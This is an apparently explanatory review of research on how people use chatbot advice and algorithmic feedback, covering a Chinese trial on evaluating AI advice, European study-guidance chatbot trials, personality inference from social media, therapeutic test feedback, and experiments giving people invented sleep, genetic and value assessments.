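When chatbots give poor advice, people need to recognise it, ideally without a second tool. A trial in Chongqing, China, tested whether a short course can teach this skill. It enrolled 480 second-year students in 24 classes at three vocational colleges, according to its registry entry (Xiong 2026, *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*).

Students practised making career decisions with an AI chatbot, with a method called TRACE, with both or with neither. Within each group of four classes taught by the same teacher, a computer assigned one class to each of these conditions. In TRACE, students define the decision, review the evidence, assess the alternatives, clarify their criteria, and then act and revise their choice if necessary. Over four weekly 45-minute sessions, the teachers gradually reduced the TRACE prompts until only a final cue remained.

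Students took a test in which they could still use their assigned help. Five days later, they worked on a new decision without the chatbot or TRACE, and markers scored their reasoning from 0 to 24. The students who had practised with AI also took a ten-item test in which everyone saw the same AI advice. Some of the advice was sound, and some contained a factual error, overlooked a constraint, conflicted with the person's values or lacked necessary information. To succeed on an item, a student had to respond appropriately to the advice, reach a suitable judgement and explain why. Students also took a later test without help.

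This design can test two things that the other chatbot trials can't. If students who had practised with AI alone did worse without it than students who had neither form of help, that would suggest using the chatbot had weakened their judgement. If TRACE-trained students did better on the ten-item test, that would show people can learn to rely on AI advice selectively, at least for a few weeks.

The registry entry reports no results. Xiong registered the trial on 30 August 2026, after it had finished, so readers can't use the registration to check that the main outcomes were chosen in advance. Each condition had only six classes, so one unusually strong class could noticeably affect the result.

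Of the 120 students in each group, 114 with both AI and TRACE took the ten-item test, compared with 103 with AI alone. This difference in dropout could have hidden a small benefit of the training. For example, if those who took the test averaged 5 out of 10 in both groups and the missing students would have averaged 3, the true averages would be 4.9 with TRACE and about 4.7 without it.

### Trials of study and career guidance

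Several European teams have registered trials of chatbots that help young people decide what to study. In Denmark, *Can AI Guidance Improve University Programme Decisions?* (Kohler, 2026) compares a chatbot with the national information website. In Germany, *AI and Study Choice* (Hertweck, 2026) has a planned sample of 15,000 school students. In Belgium, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of an AI-Based Guidance Tool for Post-Secondary Planning* (De Witte and Polanco-Jimenez, 2025) focuses on students from migrant backgrounds.

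| Trial | Planned participants | Comparison | Main outcomes | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark (Kohler) | About 2,000 people aged 19 to 21 | Chatbot or national website | Changes in preferred programmes, whether people apply, knowledge, confidence and stress | None posted |
| Germany (Hertweck) | 15,000 students in their last years of school | Chatbot that only answers questions, one that also describes the fields a student named, or one that also suggests specific programmes | Beliefs about fit, changes in plans, certainty and quality of the match | None posted |
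| Belgium (De Witte and Polanco-Jimenez) | 800 secondary school students | Chatbot with a neutral, friendly, mentoring or storytelling style | Intention to enrol in higher education | None posted |

Only the Danish trial can show whether a chatbot does better than an ordinary website, because everyone in the other two uses a chatbot. It also draws on the most informative records, since Kohler will link participants to government data on their applications and on whether they later drop out. Kohler will also compare students' estimates of their chance of admission with a model's estimate, to test whether the chatbot corrects mistaken beliefs, as the warnings in Chile did.

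Even so, the trial may be too small to detect an effect on dropout. If 15% of the control group dropped out and all 2,000 people enrolled, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 4.5 percentage points. Some participants will not enrol, so the difference would have to be larger. The researchers also expect only about 5% of invited people to take part, and those who do may be unusually interested in advice.

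The German team plans a follow-up survey in September 2027 to learn which subjects students chose. The Belgian trial mainly measures students' intentions, although it also records whether they request a university information pack. Its most elaborate chatbot adds simulated stories from peers to encouragement and exercises in planning ahead. If that version raises intentions most, the researchers won't know whether students learned something about their prospects or found the chatbot more persuasive.

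*Experimental Study on the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2026), a smaller study in Shenzhen, China, had 93 students rate jobs for an imaginary job seeker. Some saw AI advice that pointed out when a job suited the person's hobbies better than their skills. The study finished in March 2026, but its results have not been posted. Because the students judged jobs for someone else, the results will show whether AI advice changes their idea of a good match, but not whether they would take such advice about their own careers.

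## Studies of personality and value profiles

A chatbot needs a reasonably accurate picture of a person to recommend a career that suits them. A profile inferred from someone's writing or clicks would be most useful if they learned something new about themselves from it, but that is also the hardest thing to prove.

### Facebook Likes against friends and spouses

The best-known attempt to infer personality this way is *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell. They studied 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. A computer model estimated each person's Big Five trait scores from their Facebook Likes (the articles, videos, artists and other items they had clicked to endorse). Facebook friends judged the same people with a 10-item questionnaire.

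The researchers measured how well both sets of judgements correlated with the volunteers' own scores. A correlation of 0 means two sets of scores are unrelated, and 1 means they line up perfectly. The model's correlation was 0.56 and the friends' was 0.49. According to Stanford News' *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality*, the model needed 10 Likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227, so a typical person's spouse was probably still slightly more accurate than the model.

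Neither correlation is high enough for a dependable profile. If the scores follow a bell curve, a model with a correlation of 0.56 would put about 69 in 100 people on the same side of the average as their own questionnaire. Friends would do so for about 66. If the five traits are independent, the model would match the questionnaire in this way on all five for only about 15 people in 100.

The comparison also favoured the model, because the researchers had trained it on volunteers' Likes and questionnaire scores to predict the same kind of scores they then tested it on. The friends had no such training, and their ten-question form had only about two questions for each trait.

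### Checking a profile against something other than self-report

A match with people's own answers can't show that a model describes them more accurately than they describe themselves. A model whose estimates correlated perfectly with their answers would only reproduce those answers. If a man calls himself patient but his friends, his colleagues and the model all rate him as impatient, they may well be right. A study that used his own answers as the standard would still count the model's estimate as an error.

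*A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* follows the psychologist David Funder in recommending several tests of whether a judgement about a person is accurate. Researchers can ask whether it agrees with the person's own judgement, whether other people agree with it, and whether it predicts what the person does.

The 2015 study included a test of the last kind, in which the model's personality scores predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' ratings did. For some outcomes, they also did better than the volunteers' own questionnaire scores. This is the study's best evidence that a model can pick up something people leave out when they describe themselves.

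But a model can outdo a questionnaire more easily than it can outdo a person's own self-knowledge. A woman who drinks heavily may score as ordinary on a personality test, and a model may correctly guess from her Likes that she drinks, but she already knows how much she drinks. To tell her something new, the model would have to predict something she can't easily observe, such as whether she would still like a job after two years. The model's scores may also reflect more than personality. If people who like certain political pages tend to describe themselves as open to new ideas, a model's "openness" score will partly measure politics, and so will predict political attitudes rather well.

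Language models can now infer traits directly from text. *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For 68 of the users, the researchers also had ratings by Facebook friends, a standard that did not depend on self-report. The models' scores agreed with the friends' ratings about as well as the users' own scores did, with average correlations of 0.27 for GPT-3.5, 0.28 for GPT-4 and 0.30 for the users.

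That conclusion is uncertain because the sample was only 68 people. For a single trait, a correlation of 0.28 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.49, so the models could be much worse or much better than self-report. Friends and users also agreed far less here than in the 2015 study. Both models are several generations old, and a newer one might infer more from the same posts, though the posts would still leave out what people keep off social media.

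If the result holds up, such a profile might be most useful as an outside view. A woman who thinks of herself as relaxed could learn that her posts come across as tense. She would then have to decide whether her posts or her own impression is the better guide to her personality.

Neither study tested values, which are harder to check than traits. Two people may both say they value family and ambition, and the difference between them may show only when a promotion means moving away from their parents. Researchers could test whether a value profile predicts that choice, but they would also need to ask people later whether they stood by it, since people do not always act on their values.

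### Talking through a test result

An accurate profile does not necessarily help the person who receives it. Most research on whether it does comes from counselling and psychotherapy. Poston and Hanson's *Meta-Analysis of Psychological Assessment as a Therapeutic Intervention* (2010) combined 17 studies, published between 1954 and 2007, in which a total of 1,496 people took a psychological test and received feedback based on their real results. The average effect size was 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.53) in favour of the feedback.

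The most developed version is therapeutic assessment, designed by the psychologist Stephen Finn. The client first says what she wants to find out, such as why she keeps quarrelling with her sister. The assessor asks about her background and any bad experiences with earlier tests, then goes through the results with her and tries to answer her question. *Therapeutic Assessment Efficacy*, a later meta-analysis, describes the tests as "empathy magnifiers". Methods of this kind typically take two to five sessions, according to *A systematic research review of collaborative assessment methods*, and they offer much more than an app that displays five trait scores in a few seconds.

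The average effect mixes different kinds of comparisons. In seven of the 18 comparisons that Poston and Hanson combined, both groups got feedback but in different ways, such as in conversation or in writing. The table shows the eight comparisons between people who got feedback and people who did not.

| Outcome | People | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-understanding, self-esteem and opinion of the feedback | 83 | 0.85 |
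| Symptoms, self-esteem and hope among students awaiting therapy | 60 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of self-ratings | 120 | 0.68 |
| Confidence and beliefs about career decisions | 77 | 0.62 |
| Drinking among clients | 42 | 0.54 |
| Symptoms and self-esteem | 60 | 0.35 |
| Changes in career goals, and how specific and certain they were | 205 | 0.27 |
| Binge drinking among problem drinkers | 306 | 0.21 |

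The average across these eight comparisons, weighted by size, is about 0.43, almost the same as the average for the full set. But the two largest studies found the smallest effects, which often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

Some of the largest gains were in how people felt about themselves. In the first study in the table, the effect was 1.50 on people's sense of understanding themselves and 0.51 on self-esteem. Feeling that they understand themselves is weak evidence that they do, since people also find invented profiles convincing. The result for accurate self-ratings is also ambiguous. If "accurate" meant closer to the test score, the measure could not distinguish people who learned something from people who simply accepted the score.

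Poston and Hanson found an even larger effect, 1.12, on what happened in the sessions, such as how well client and therapist worked together. This figure comes from two studies with 68 people in total.

### Missing results and mixed treatments

Lilienfeld, Garb and Wood (2011), in *Unresolved Questions Concerning the Effectiveness of Psychological Assessment as a Therapeutic Intervention*, argued that the meta-analysis may have overstated the benefit. They reported that Poston and Hanson had, without explanation, left out 17 non-significant results from five of the 17 studies.

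One of those five studies contributed an effect of 1.39, the largest in the analysis, based on two of its seven results. With all seven, its average would have been about 0.7. In another study, feedback reduced binge drinking among problem drinkers. The analysis included that result but omitted the one for other drinkers, who if anything drank slightly more after feedback. Poston and Hanson also left out some significant benefits from a study of suicidal patients, so the omissions did not all favor feedback.

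At least three of the studies combined feedback with therapy. In the study of suicidal patients, therapists and patients wrote a treatment plan together, and the researchers compared past medical records instead of randomly assigning patients. In the study of drinking among clients, some received their results in a style close to motivational interviewing, an established form of counselling. Any of these people might have improved without the feedback.

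Lilienfeld and colleagues also objected that none of the studies had a control group that received invented results, so the benefit might have come from feeling understood rather than from accurate information. They still considered the method promising and thought therapists should share test results with clients.

One trial tested the effect of a personality profile by itself. Lima and others randomised 134 patients at a university clinic, and therapists saw results from the MMPI-2, a long questionnaire on personality and mental health, for only half of them. The patients whose therapists had the results did no better on any measure. Because the results went to therapists, the trial doesn't show what would have happened if the patients had seen them.

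### Feedback that made performance worse

Much more research covers feedback on how well people perform a task. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a 1996 meta-analysis by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, combined 607 comparisons between people who received feedback and people who did not. These came from 131 studies with 12,652 participants, according to CEBMa, a centre for evidence-based management. The average effect was 0.41, about the same as Poston and Hanson's, but feedback made performance worse in more than a third of the comparisons, and chance alone could not explain the variation.

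On average, news of failure and news of success had similar effects, so criticism was not the main problem. In a later summary, *Feedback Interventions*, Kluger and DeNisi (1998) attribute the harm to where feedback directs attention. People compare feedback with a goal and try to close the gap, but they can attend to only a few gaps at once. When feedback makes people think about themselves instead of the task, it uses up concentration and provokes feelings that can interfere with the task.

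The results broadly fit this explanation. Feedback helped less when it contained praise or destructive criticism. It helped more on simple or familiar tasks, so the people who most needed help tended to benefit least. It also helped more when people had a goal to compare it with. However, Kluger and DeNisi found these patterns by comparing studies, and studies that used praise may have differed in other ways from those that did not.

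Suppose a student has been handing in essays late. One tool ranks her in the bottom fifth for conscientiousness, which describes what kind of person she is compared with others. Another shows that she handed in two of her last five essays late and started both of those in the final week. This feedback is about the task, and she can easily turn it into a goal, such as starting ten days before the deadline. On Kluger and DeNisi's account, a bare personality profile is a risky form of feedback, while a step count with a daily target is fairly safe. Their evidence concerns performance on tasks, though, so applying it to decisions such as choosing a career is a guess.

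People's enthusiasm for feedback is a poor guide to its value. An influential 1956 review took people's liking for feedback as evidence that it improves performance, but Kluger and DeNisi objected that wanting feedback is different from wanting to do better. The same objection applies to an app that cites its user ratings as evidence that it works.

Most of this feedback came from people. In Poston and Hanson's studies, a counsellor or therapist often explained the results. Kluger and DeNisi's everyday examples are performance appraisals, grades and teaching evaluations. They also mention a mechanical device that showed students at once whether their answers to multiple-choice questions were right. The device improved learning in most cases but made it worse in others, such as Russian vocabulary. An algorithm's criticism might hurt less than a manager's because nobody is disappointed, or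 more because it seems objective.

### Becoming more like the chatbot

A chatbot may change how people see themselves even without giving them feedback on their personality. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, an experiment presented at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference. The 92 participants, US adults with an average age of 39, rated how well 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100%. They then chatted with GPT-4o for about nine minutes on average and rated themselves again.

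The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two lists of topics. Half chose from personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and half from topics such as why cats are so popular on the internet. To measure the chatbot's personality, the researchers had GPT-4o fill in the same 20-trait scale 100 times and averaged its answers. The participants' average view of the chatbot closely matched this profile.

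The table shows the average gap per trait, in percentage points, calculated from the study's totals for all 20 traits.

| Average gap per trait | Before the chat | After the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Participant and chatbot, personal topics | 20.9 | 19.2 |
| Participant and chatbot, other topics | 22.7 | 21.9 |
| Any two participants, personal topics | 26.6 | 25.3 |

People who discussed personal topics moved about 1.8 points per trait closer to the chatbot, compared with 0.8 points in the other group. Only the first change was statistically significant, and the difference between the groups was also significant. The first change was small relative to how much people varied in their distance from the chatbot (d = 0.22). Participants' ratings of any one trait changed by about 8 points on average between the two surveys, but most of these changes cancelled out instead of bringing people closer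 to the chatbot.

The participants who discussed personal topics also became slightly more like one another. Li and colleagues compared all 1,035 pairs of the 46 people in that group and found a highly significant drop in the differences between them. But each person appears in 45 of those pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the test overstates the significance of the drop. People who give extreme answers the first time also tend to give milder ones the second time, which would bring their answers closer together even without a chatbot. Running the same comparison for the other group would have helped to rule this out, but the researchers did not do so.

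The chatbot seems to have had this effect without describing its users. Only 13 of the 1,919 exchanges mentioned a trait on the scale. Of the 46 people who discussed personal topics, 33 said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. Shifts tended to be larger in longer conversations, and people who moved closer to the chatbot tended to enjoy the conversation more, but these are only correlations.

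The experiment can't show that people were copying the chatbot's personality, because everyone talked to the same chatbot and no comparison group talked to a person or wrote in a diary. Thinking about one's dreams for nine minutes might make anyone feel more cheerful and curious, and if the chatbot also scored high on those traits, people would appear to become more like it. A stronger test would randomly assign people to chatbots with opposite personalities and measure whether they changed in opposite directions.

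Li and colleagues measured the change immediately after a single chat, so nobody knows whether it lasted until the next day. They suggest that small shifts could build up over repeated conversations and make millions of users of the same model more alike. But the shifts could equally fade, or stop once people have changed a little.

People may be more open to influence from a chatbot that agrees with them. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,000 people discussed a controversial topic with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot argued for or against the motion and whether it acted extroverted or introverted. People found the chatbot more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Matching their personality had little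 or no benefit, and introverts rated the introverted chatbot as less trustworthy and competent. If the same is true when chatbots describe their users, people may judge a profile partly by whether the chatbot agrees with them on other topics.

### From a profile to a decision

Very few studies have given people a personality or value profile made by an algorithm and then recorded a real decision. The Facebook study tested how accurate its profiles were, not how the volunteers would have used them. Li and colleagues changed how people described themselves but did not track their later choices. Much of the evidence that real feedback helps comes from studies in which a person explained questionnaire results and the outcomes were measures such as self-esteem.

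The two career studies in Poston and Hanson's table of feedback trials come closest to measuring decisions. In the larger one, with 205 people, feedback had effects of 0.26 on how specific and certain people's career goals were, and 0.18 on whether they changed their goal. The smaller one measured people's confidence in making career decisions and their beliefs about how much control they had. These outcomes don't show whether people made good plans or ended up in work that suited them.

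A direct test would take students who are about to choose a course and assign them at random to three groups. One would get a profile from their own questionnaire answers, another a profile that a model inferred from their writing, and the third no profile. A year later, the researchers would ask the students whether they would choose the same course again. If 70% of those without a profile said yes, the trial would need about 1,250 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 75%. That is nearly as many as took part in all 17 of Poston and Hanson's studies combined.

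## Experiments that gave people false information about themselves

As Lilienfeld and colleagues objected, the studies of real test feedback had no control group that received invented results, so they can't show whether people benefited from accurate information or just from feeling understood.

Other researchers have run short experiments that gave people invented sleep scores, genetic results, mood readings and assessments of their values. This feedback often changed how people felt and sometimes how their bodies responded. The evidence that it changed their decisions is much weaker.

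### What an invented result can isolate

Suppose people who see their sleep score each morning rate their energy half a point higher than people who don't. If people who see a random score gain the same half point, the gain can't come from the score's accuracy. If they gain only 0.3 points, the other 0.2 is a rough estimate of what accuracy adds.

Most of these experiments only compare people given invented good news with people given invented bad news. A difference between the two groups shows that the message matters, but finding out whether the good news helped or the bad news did harm requires a third group that gets no news.

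False feedback is most informative when a belief alone can produce the outcome, such as feeling rested. In Chile, a false warning about school places would probably also have led families to add schools to their applications. But expecting a place doesn't secure one, and an extra school helps only a family that was really at risk of missing out, so the benefit of the warnings depended on their accuracy.

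### Invented sleep scores

Gavriloff and colleagues (2018), in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*, gave 63 people with insomnia a watch that combined a movement sensor with a sleep diary. At each person's usual time for getting up, the watch showed an invented result for sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep. The researchers randomly assigned 31 people to see a good result and 32 to see a bad one. Everyone rated their symptoms just before seeing the result, and again at noon, at three o'clock and in a laboratory that evening.

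By the evening, people with the bad result felt less alert (d = 0.79) and more sleepy and tired (d = 0.55) than people with the good one. By noon, mood and alertness had already risen more among people with the good result. The groups did not differ significantly on a computer test of vigilance, which measures how quickly people respond to a signal (d = 0.12), or in how strongly sleep-related material drew their attention (d = 0.20).

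The scores changed how alert people felt, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect on how well they functioned. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the vigilance result runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.6, so a moderate effect remains possible. The interval for alertness, about 0.3 to 1.3, is just as wide but excludes zero.

The result matters for interpreting NITE, in which Spina and colleagues found that people with insomnia felt better about their sleep after seeing and discussing their Fitbit data. The data were generally more reassuring than the participants' own estimates, and a reassuring number can evidently make people with insomnia feel better for a day whether or not it is true.

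Healthy sleepers may be less easily swayed by false feedback. Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, recruited 54 people who slept well and told them they were helping to develop a scoring algorithm. After a week of sleep diaries, each person got an email with either a score of 92 out of 100 and a smiling face or a score of 22 and an unhappy one. Over the next week, the groups did not differ significantly in how much their minds raced at bedtime, how anxious they felt or how they said they slept.

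This doesn't contradict the insomnia experiment, because Gavriloff and colleagues asked people how they felt during the day after seeing a score, while Robson and colleagues asked about bedtime thoughts and later nights. The healthy sleepers saw only one score, and the researchers couldn't tell how long anyone had looked at it. Someone who sleeps well might have dismissed a score of 22 as a mistake. Only 46 people provided complete data, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

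### Placebo sleep

The best-known experiments on this question measured performance. In *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, Draganich and Erdal (2014) gave 50 college students a five-minute lesson on REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most vividly. They told the students that adults normally spend 20% to 25% of the night in REM, and that people below that range tend to do worse on tests of learning and memory.

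The experimenter then attached sensors to each student and falsely claimed that a new technique could measure the previous night's REM sleep from traces left in the body. Students watched the experimenter use a fake spreadsheet to calculate their result, which was randomly assigned as either 28.7% or 16.2%. The experimenter also told them that people are poor judges of how well they have slept.

The students then took a demanding arithmetic test, in which a recording reads out a digit every 1.6 seconds and the listener must add each digit to the one before it. Students led to believe they had slept well averaged 34.8 correct answers out of 50, and those led to believe they had slept badly averaged 22.1. The students' own sense of how well they had slept did not predict their scores.

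That gap is about two standard deviations, which is very large for a few minutes of persuasion. One reason to doubt it is that the experimenter who ran the test knew which figure each student had received. Draganich and Erdal therefore repeated the experiment with 56 new students and had someone who didn't know the hypothesis give the tests in another room. The gap halved, to 32.2 against 26.2, an effect size of about 0.8.

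The second experiment added three more tests. Students with the good figure also came up with more words beginning with a given letter (51.0 against 43.9), but did not do significantly better at matching symbols to numbers or repeating strings of digits. Draganich and Erdal had expected no difference on the digit test, because real sleep loss rarely affects it. If the students with the bad figure had stopped trying, they should have done worse on everything. But 56 students are too few to tell whether the effect was limited to certain tests or the results varied by chance.

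Another 58 students took the tests without any false feedback. Comparing them with the two feedback groups could have shown whether the good figure helped or the bad one hurt, but Draganich and Erdal compared the feedback groups with published averages for adults instead. They suggest that the bad figure lowered scores on the arithmetic test and the good figure raised them on the word test. This is weak evidence, because the published averages come from other people tested under other conditions.

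Sleep researchers criticised the work at the time. According to The Conversation's *Think positively about sleep by all means*, nobody had recorded how long the students actually slept, and the differences in performance were too small to matter in daily life. Random assignment largely answers the first criticism, since it should have spread good and bad sleepers across both groups. The performance gap was 6 to 13 correct answers out of 50, which is not small, and the more serious worry is that it is too large to be believable.

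No other team seems to have published a direct replication. The closest follow-up is *Manipulating sleep duration perception changes cognitive performance* (2020), in which 16 healthy people could sleep for up to eight hours on one night and up to five on the next. The researchers ran the clocks they saw fast, slow or normally, so that some people believed a five-hour night had lasted eight hours, or the reverse.

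People reacted faster after a short night if they thought it had been long, and more slowly after a long night if they thought it had been short. Slow brain waves, which tend to increase when people need sleep, also rose less after a short night that people believed had been long. However, wrongly believing that a night had been short did not increase them. The researchers call their analysis exploratory, meaning they had not fixed the outcomes in advance, and they ask for a study that does. Because the experiment had only 16 participants, its results justify little beyond running that study.

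The vigilance results from the clock study and the insomnia experiment conflict. One possible explanation is that the people with insomnia took their test in the evening, many hours after seeing the score. Another is that a rigged clock is more convincing than a watch's rating. The difference could also be due to chance, given the sizes of the two samples.

### A randomly chosen genetic result

Expectations about food can change the body's response to it. Draganich and Erdal describe an experiment in which people drank a 380-calorie milkshake. Levels of ghrelin, a gut hormone linked to hunger, fell more steeply afterwards when the researchers called it an "indulgent" 620-calorie shake than when they called it a "sensible" 140-calorie one.

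True information can also change expectations. In another study, hotel maids who learned that their work counted as exercise had lower weight and blood pressure a month later than maids who hadn't learned this. The informed maids might also have worked harder or eaten differently during that month, whereas people in the milkshake study had less opportunity to change their behavior.

Turnwald and colleagues (2018), in *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk*, tested whether a belief about one's own genes could have similar effects. They checked participants' DNA for a variant linked to obesity, then randomly told each person that the result was "high-risk" or "protected", regardless of the actual result. In one experiment, 116 people received a result about their capacity for exercise and then exercised while the researchers measured their breathing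 and endurance. In the other, 107 people received a result about how readily they feel full and then ate.

People's bodies responded in line with the result they were given, even though it was assigned at random. In the first experiment, the result changed how long people could run, how hard the exercise felt and how their heart and lungs responded. In the second, it changed how full people felt after eating and their bodies' signals of fullness.

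The researchers also knew everyone's real genes, so they could compare the effect of the gene with the effect of the message. The running times below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| | Told "protected" | Told "high-risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Has the protective variant | 12 min 0 s | 11 min 20 s |
| Has the high-risk variant | 11 min 40 s | 11 min 0 s |

Here the message makes a 40-second difference and the gene makes a 20-second difference. Outside an experiment, everyone gets a true result, so only the top-left and bottom-right groups exist. A researcher who compared them would find a one-minute gap and might attribute all of it to genetics.

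What people were told about their gene sometimes had a larger effect than the gene itself. This is striking, but less so than it seems, because a single common variant usually has a tiny effect. Turnwald and colleagues suggest that telling people about a risk could change the risk itself. Their experiments found changes during one bout of exercise and after one meal, but did not show that anyone became more or less likely to be obese.

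These experiments probably don't contradict the trials of real genetic scores, in which people's diet and exercise hardly changed over the following months. A woman who has just heard that she has poor genes for endurance may give up a run early, with the news fresh in her mind. Whether she goes running in six months depends on many other things, and by then she may not be thinking about her result.

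### Descriptions that fit anyone

In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer reported a classroom demonstration in which students took a personality test and later received what looked like individual readings. Every student had the same text, and they rated it as a good description of themselves. Psychologists now use the terms Barnum effect and Forer effect for people's tendency to accept vague statements about their personality as true, whether or not the statements have any basis.

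People accept fake personality profiles because the statements in them describe nearly everyone. "You can be hard on yourself, though you hide it well" is probably true of most readers, so it is reasonable to agree with it, but not to take the fit as a sign that the test measured something. If 80% of users call their profile accurate, a company can check whether the profiles are informative by showing other users a stranger's profile as if it were their own. If 75% of them also call it accurate, personalization adds almost nothing. If only 30% do, the profiles contain real information about individuals.

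In a similar experiment, *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2018) asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally, and told them that an intelligent algorithm was judging how positive or negative their writing was. A mood meter on the screen moved as they typed, but it moved at random with each word of more than four letters, while drifting slowly up or down.

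On a scale from 1 to 7, the median rating of the meter's accuracy was 5, or "slightly accurate". Nearly twice as many people called it accurate as called it inaccurate. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because a gauge that drifts up or down by chance will match the mood of about half its users, and four of the 12 participants were contacts of the researchers and had helped fix the display.

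Several people wrote that they had tested the meter by typing happy or sad words, and they still thought it worked. One blamed themselves for its errors, writing "I did not give it enough to work with". Three seemed to think it could detect more than their words expressed. One of them said the text alone should have been rated neutral or only slightly negative, but the meter's more negative rating made sense because the week had been hard. People who explain away a wrong rating like this can't learn from it that the tool is unreliable.

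### Good news is easier to believe

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, compared invented predictions attributed to an AI system, star signs and personality psychology. The 238 participants answered questions about astrology and personality, played an investment game, and then received predictions about their future investing from each supposed source. Half got favourable predictions and half got unfavourable ones, and everyone rated them on scales from 1 to 7.

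Typical participants who received a favourable prediction gave the AI's prediction an estimated validity rating of 5.1. The astrological prediction scored 0.66 lower, and the one from personality psychology scored about the same as the AI's. People rated the AI predictions higher for being personal than for being valid, and lower for being reliable or useful.

Lee and colleagues conclude that people generally found the invented predictions convincing. This holds for the favourable predictions, but unfavourable ones scored 1.19 points lower for validity, with a typical rating of about 3.9, almost exactly in the middle of the scale. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, a master's thesis on the same participants, Lee (2024) calls this preference for flattering results the personal validation effect and also finds it in ratings of reliability, usefulness and personalisation.

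People who believed the horoscope also tended to believe the AI. Those with stronger paranormal beliefs or a better opinion of AI rated its predictions higher. More analytical thinkers were no more sceptical and may have been slightly less so, though that difference was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues describe belief in AI predictions as "rational superstition".

Some of that pattern may come from how people use rating scales. Each participant rated all three predictions in one sitting on identical scales, so someone who habitually gives high ratings would appear to believe all three. More importantly, participants only rated the predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have invested differently. The thesis ends by proposing an experiment to test this.

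If the preference for good news carries over to real tools, the people who most need the information would be inclined to doubt it when it is accurate but unwelcome, and users would be inclined to accept pleasant results that are wrong. The sleep experiments suggest that this tendency is not universal, since most of Draganich and Erdal's students believed what they heard, including those who got bad news. However, those students had just watched a machine record their brain waves, which may have made the results more convincing.

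### Random assessments of what people value

Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, recorded people's choices, not just ratings. In three online studies, people decided which of two patients should receive a donor kidney. One patient would live longer with the transplant, and the other had more children or other young dependents. The researchers counted how often each person chose the patient who would live longer.

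In the first study, 91 people made ten of these choices. They then read a randomly assigned statement that, according to an AI model, they cared a lot about either life expectancy or dependents. Afterwards they made the same ten choices in a different order, and their answers barely changed. Chan and colleagues suspect that people had already settled on a rule during the first ten.

They therefore put the assessment before the choices in the second study. Its 322 participants first rated how much 14 other features of a patient, such as race, should matter. These ratings gave the imaginary AI something to analyse but could not reveal how participants weighed life expectancy against dependents. Some then read that they cared more about one of these than the other. The third study, with 369 participants, credited the assessment either to an AI or to "expert psychologists". The table shows the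 average share of choices that favoured life expectancy.

| Assessment | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI: cares more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| AI: cares more about dependents | 40% | 42% |
| Psychologists: cares more about life expectancy | not tested | 60% |
| Psychologists: cares more about dependents | not tested | 42% |

The AI's statement about life expectancy moved choices in the expected direction in both the second and third studies, but neither result reached the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.05). The second study's p-value was 0.056 on a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction and so makes significance easier to reach. The third study's was 0.15. The statement about dependents had no detectable effect in either study.

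Only the psychologists' assessment clearly shifted people's choices. It had a significantly larger effect than the same sentence from an AI, though both assessments were random. People's respect for AI may have changed since 2020, when most had never used a chatbot, so the result might be different now.

Another weakness of the third study is that Chan and colleagues excluded 59 people who could not correctly recall their assessment or its supposed source. People who barely noticed the assessment were probably the least affected by it, and nobody in the group without an assessment could be excluded for forgetting one. The exclusions could therefore have exaggerated the effect.

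In the second study, before people made any choices, the researchers asked some of them whether they agreed with the assessment they were given. About 73% of those told that they put life expectancy first agreed, as did about 69% of those told that they put dependents first. Since the assessments were random, the two groups should have held similar views, so at least 42% of people (73 + 69 − 100) would apparently have accepted either assessment, though both can't be right about the same person.

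The rest had their own opinions and acted on them. People who rejected the statement that they favoured patients with dependents chose the patient with the longer life expectancy 81% of the time, compared with 19% for people who rejected the opposite statement. An assessment seems most able to influence people who haven't yet thought about the question, who are also the people most likely to ask a tool about it.

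Earlier experiments, summarised by Chan and colleagues, suggest how such an influence might last. People sometimes revise their political opinions after seeing a false summary of answers they have just given, and the change lasts longer if they have to explain the position they supposedly took. They can apparently produce reasons for an opinion they never held, and then keep the opinion because of those reasons. Asking people for their reasons, the test that Doyle's argument suggested, may therefore fail to detect deference.

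### Guessing what the researcher wants

A student who has just heard that poor sleep harms memory, and that she slept poorly last night, may do badly because she expects to be slow. She may also do badly because cues in the experiment, which psychologists call demand characteristics, have led her to work out what the experimenter hopes to find. The first effect could happen every morning to someone who wears a tracker, but the second would disappear outside the laboratory.

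Draganich and Erdal tried to rule out the second explanation. Among students who got no false feedback but knew the study was about sleep, they checked whether those who felt they had slept well scored higher. The link was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that guessing the aim played little part. But these students had received no message to live up to, so the check doesn't show how someone would react to one. The correlations were also around 0.3 for two of the four tests, and a group of 29 is too small to tell whether the true link is zero or sizeable.

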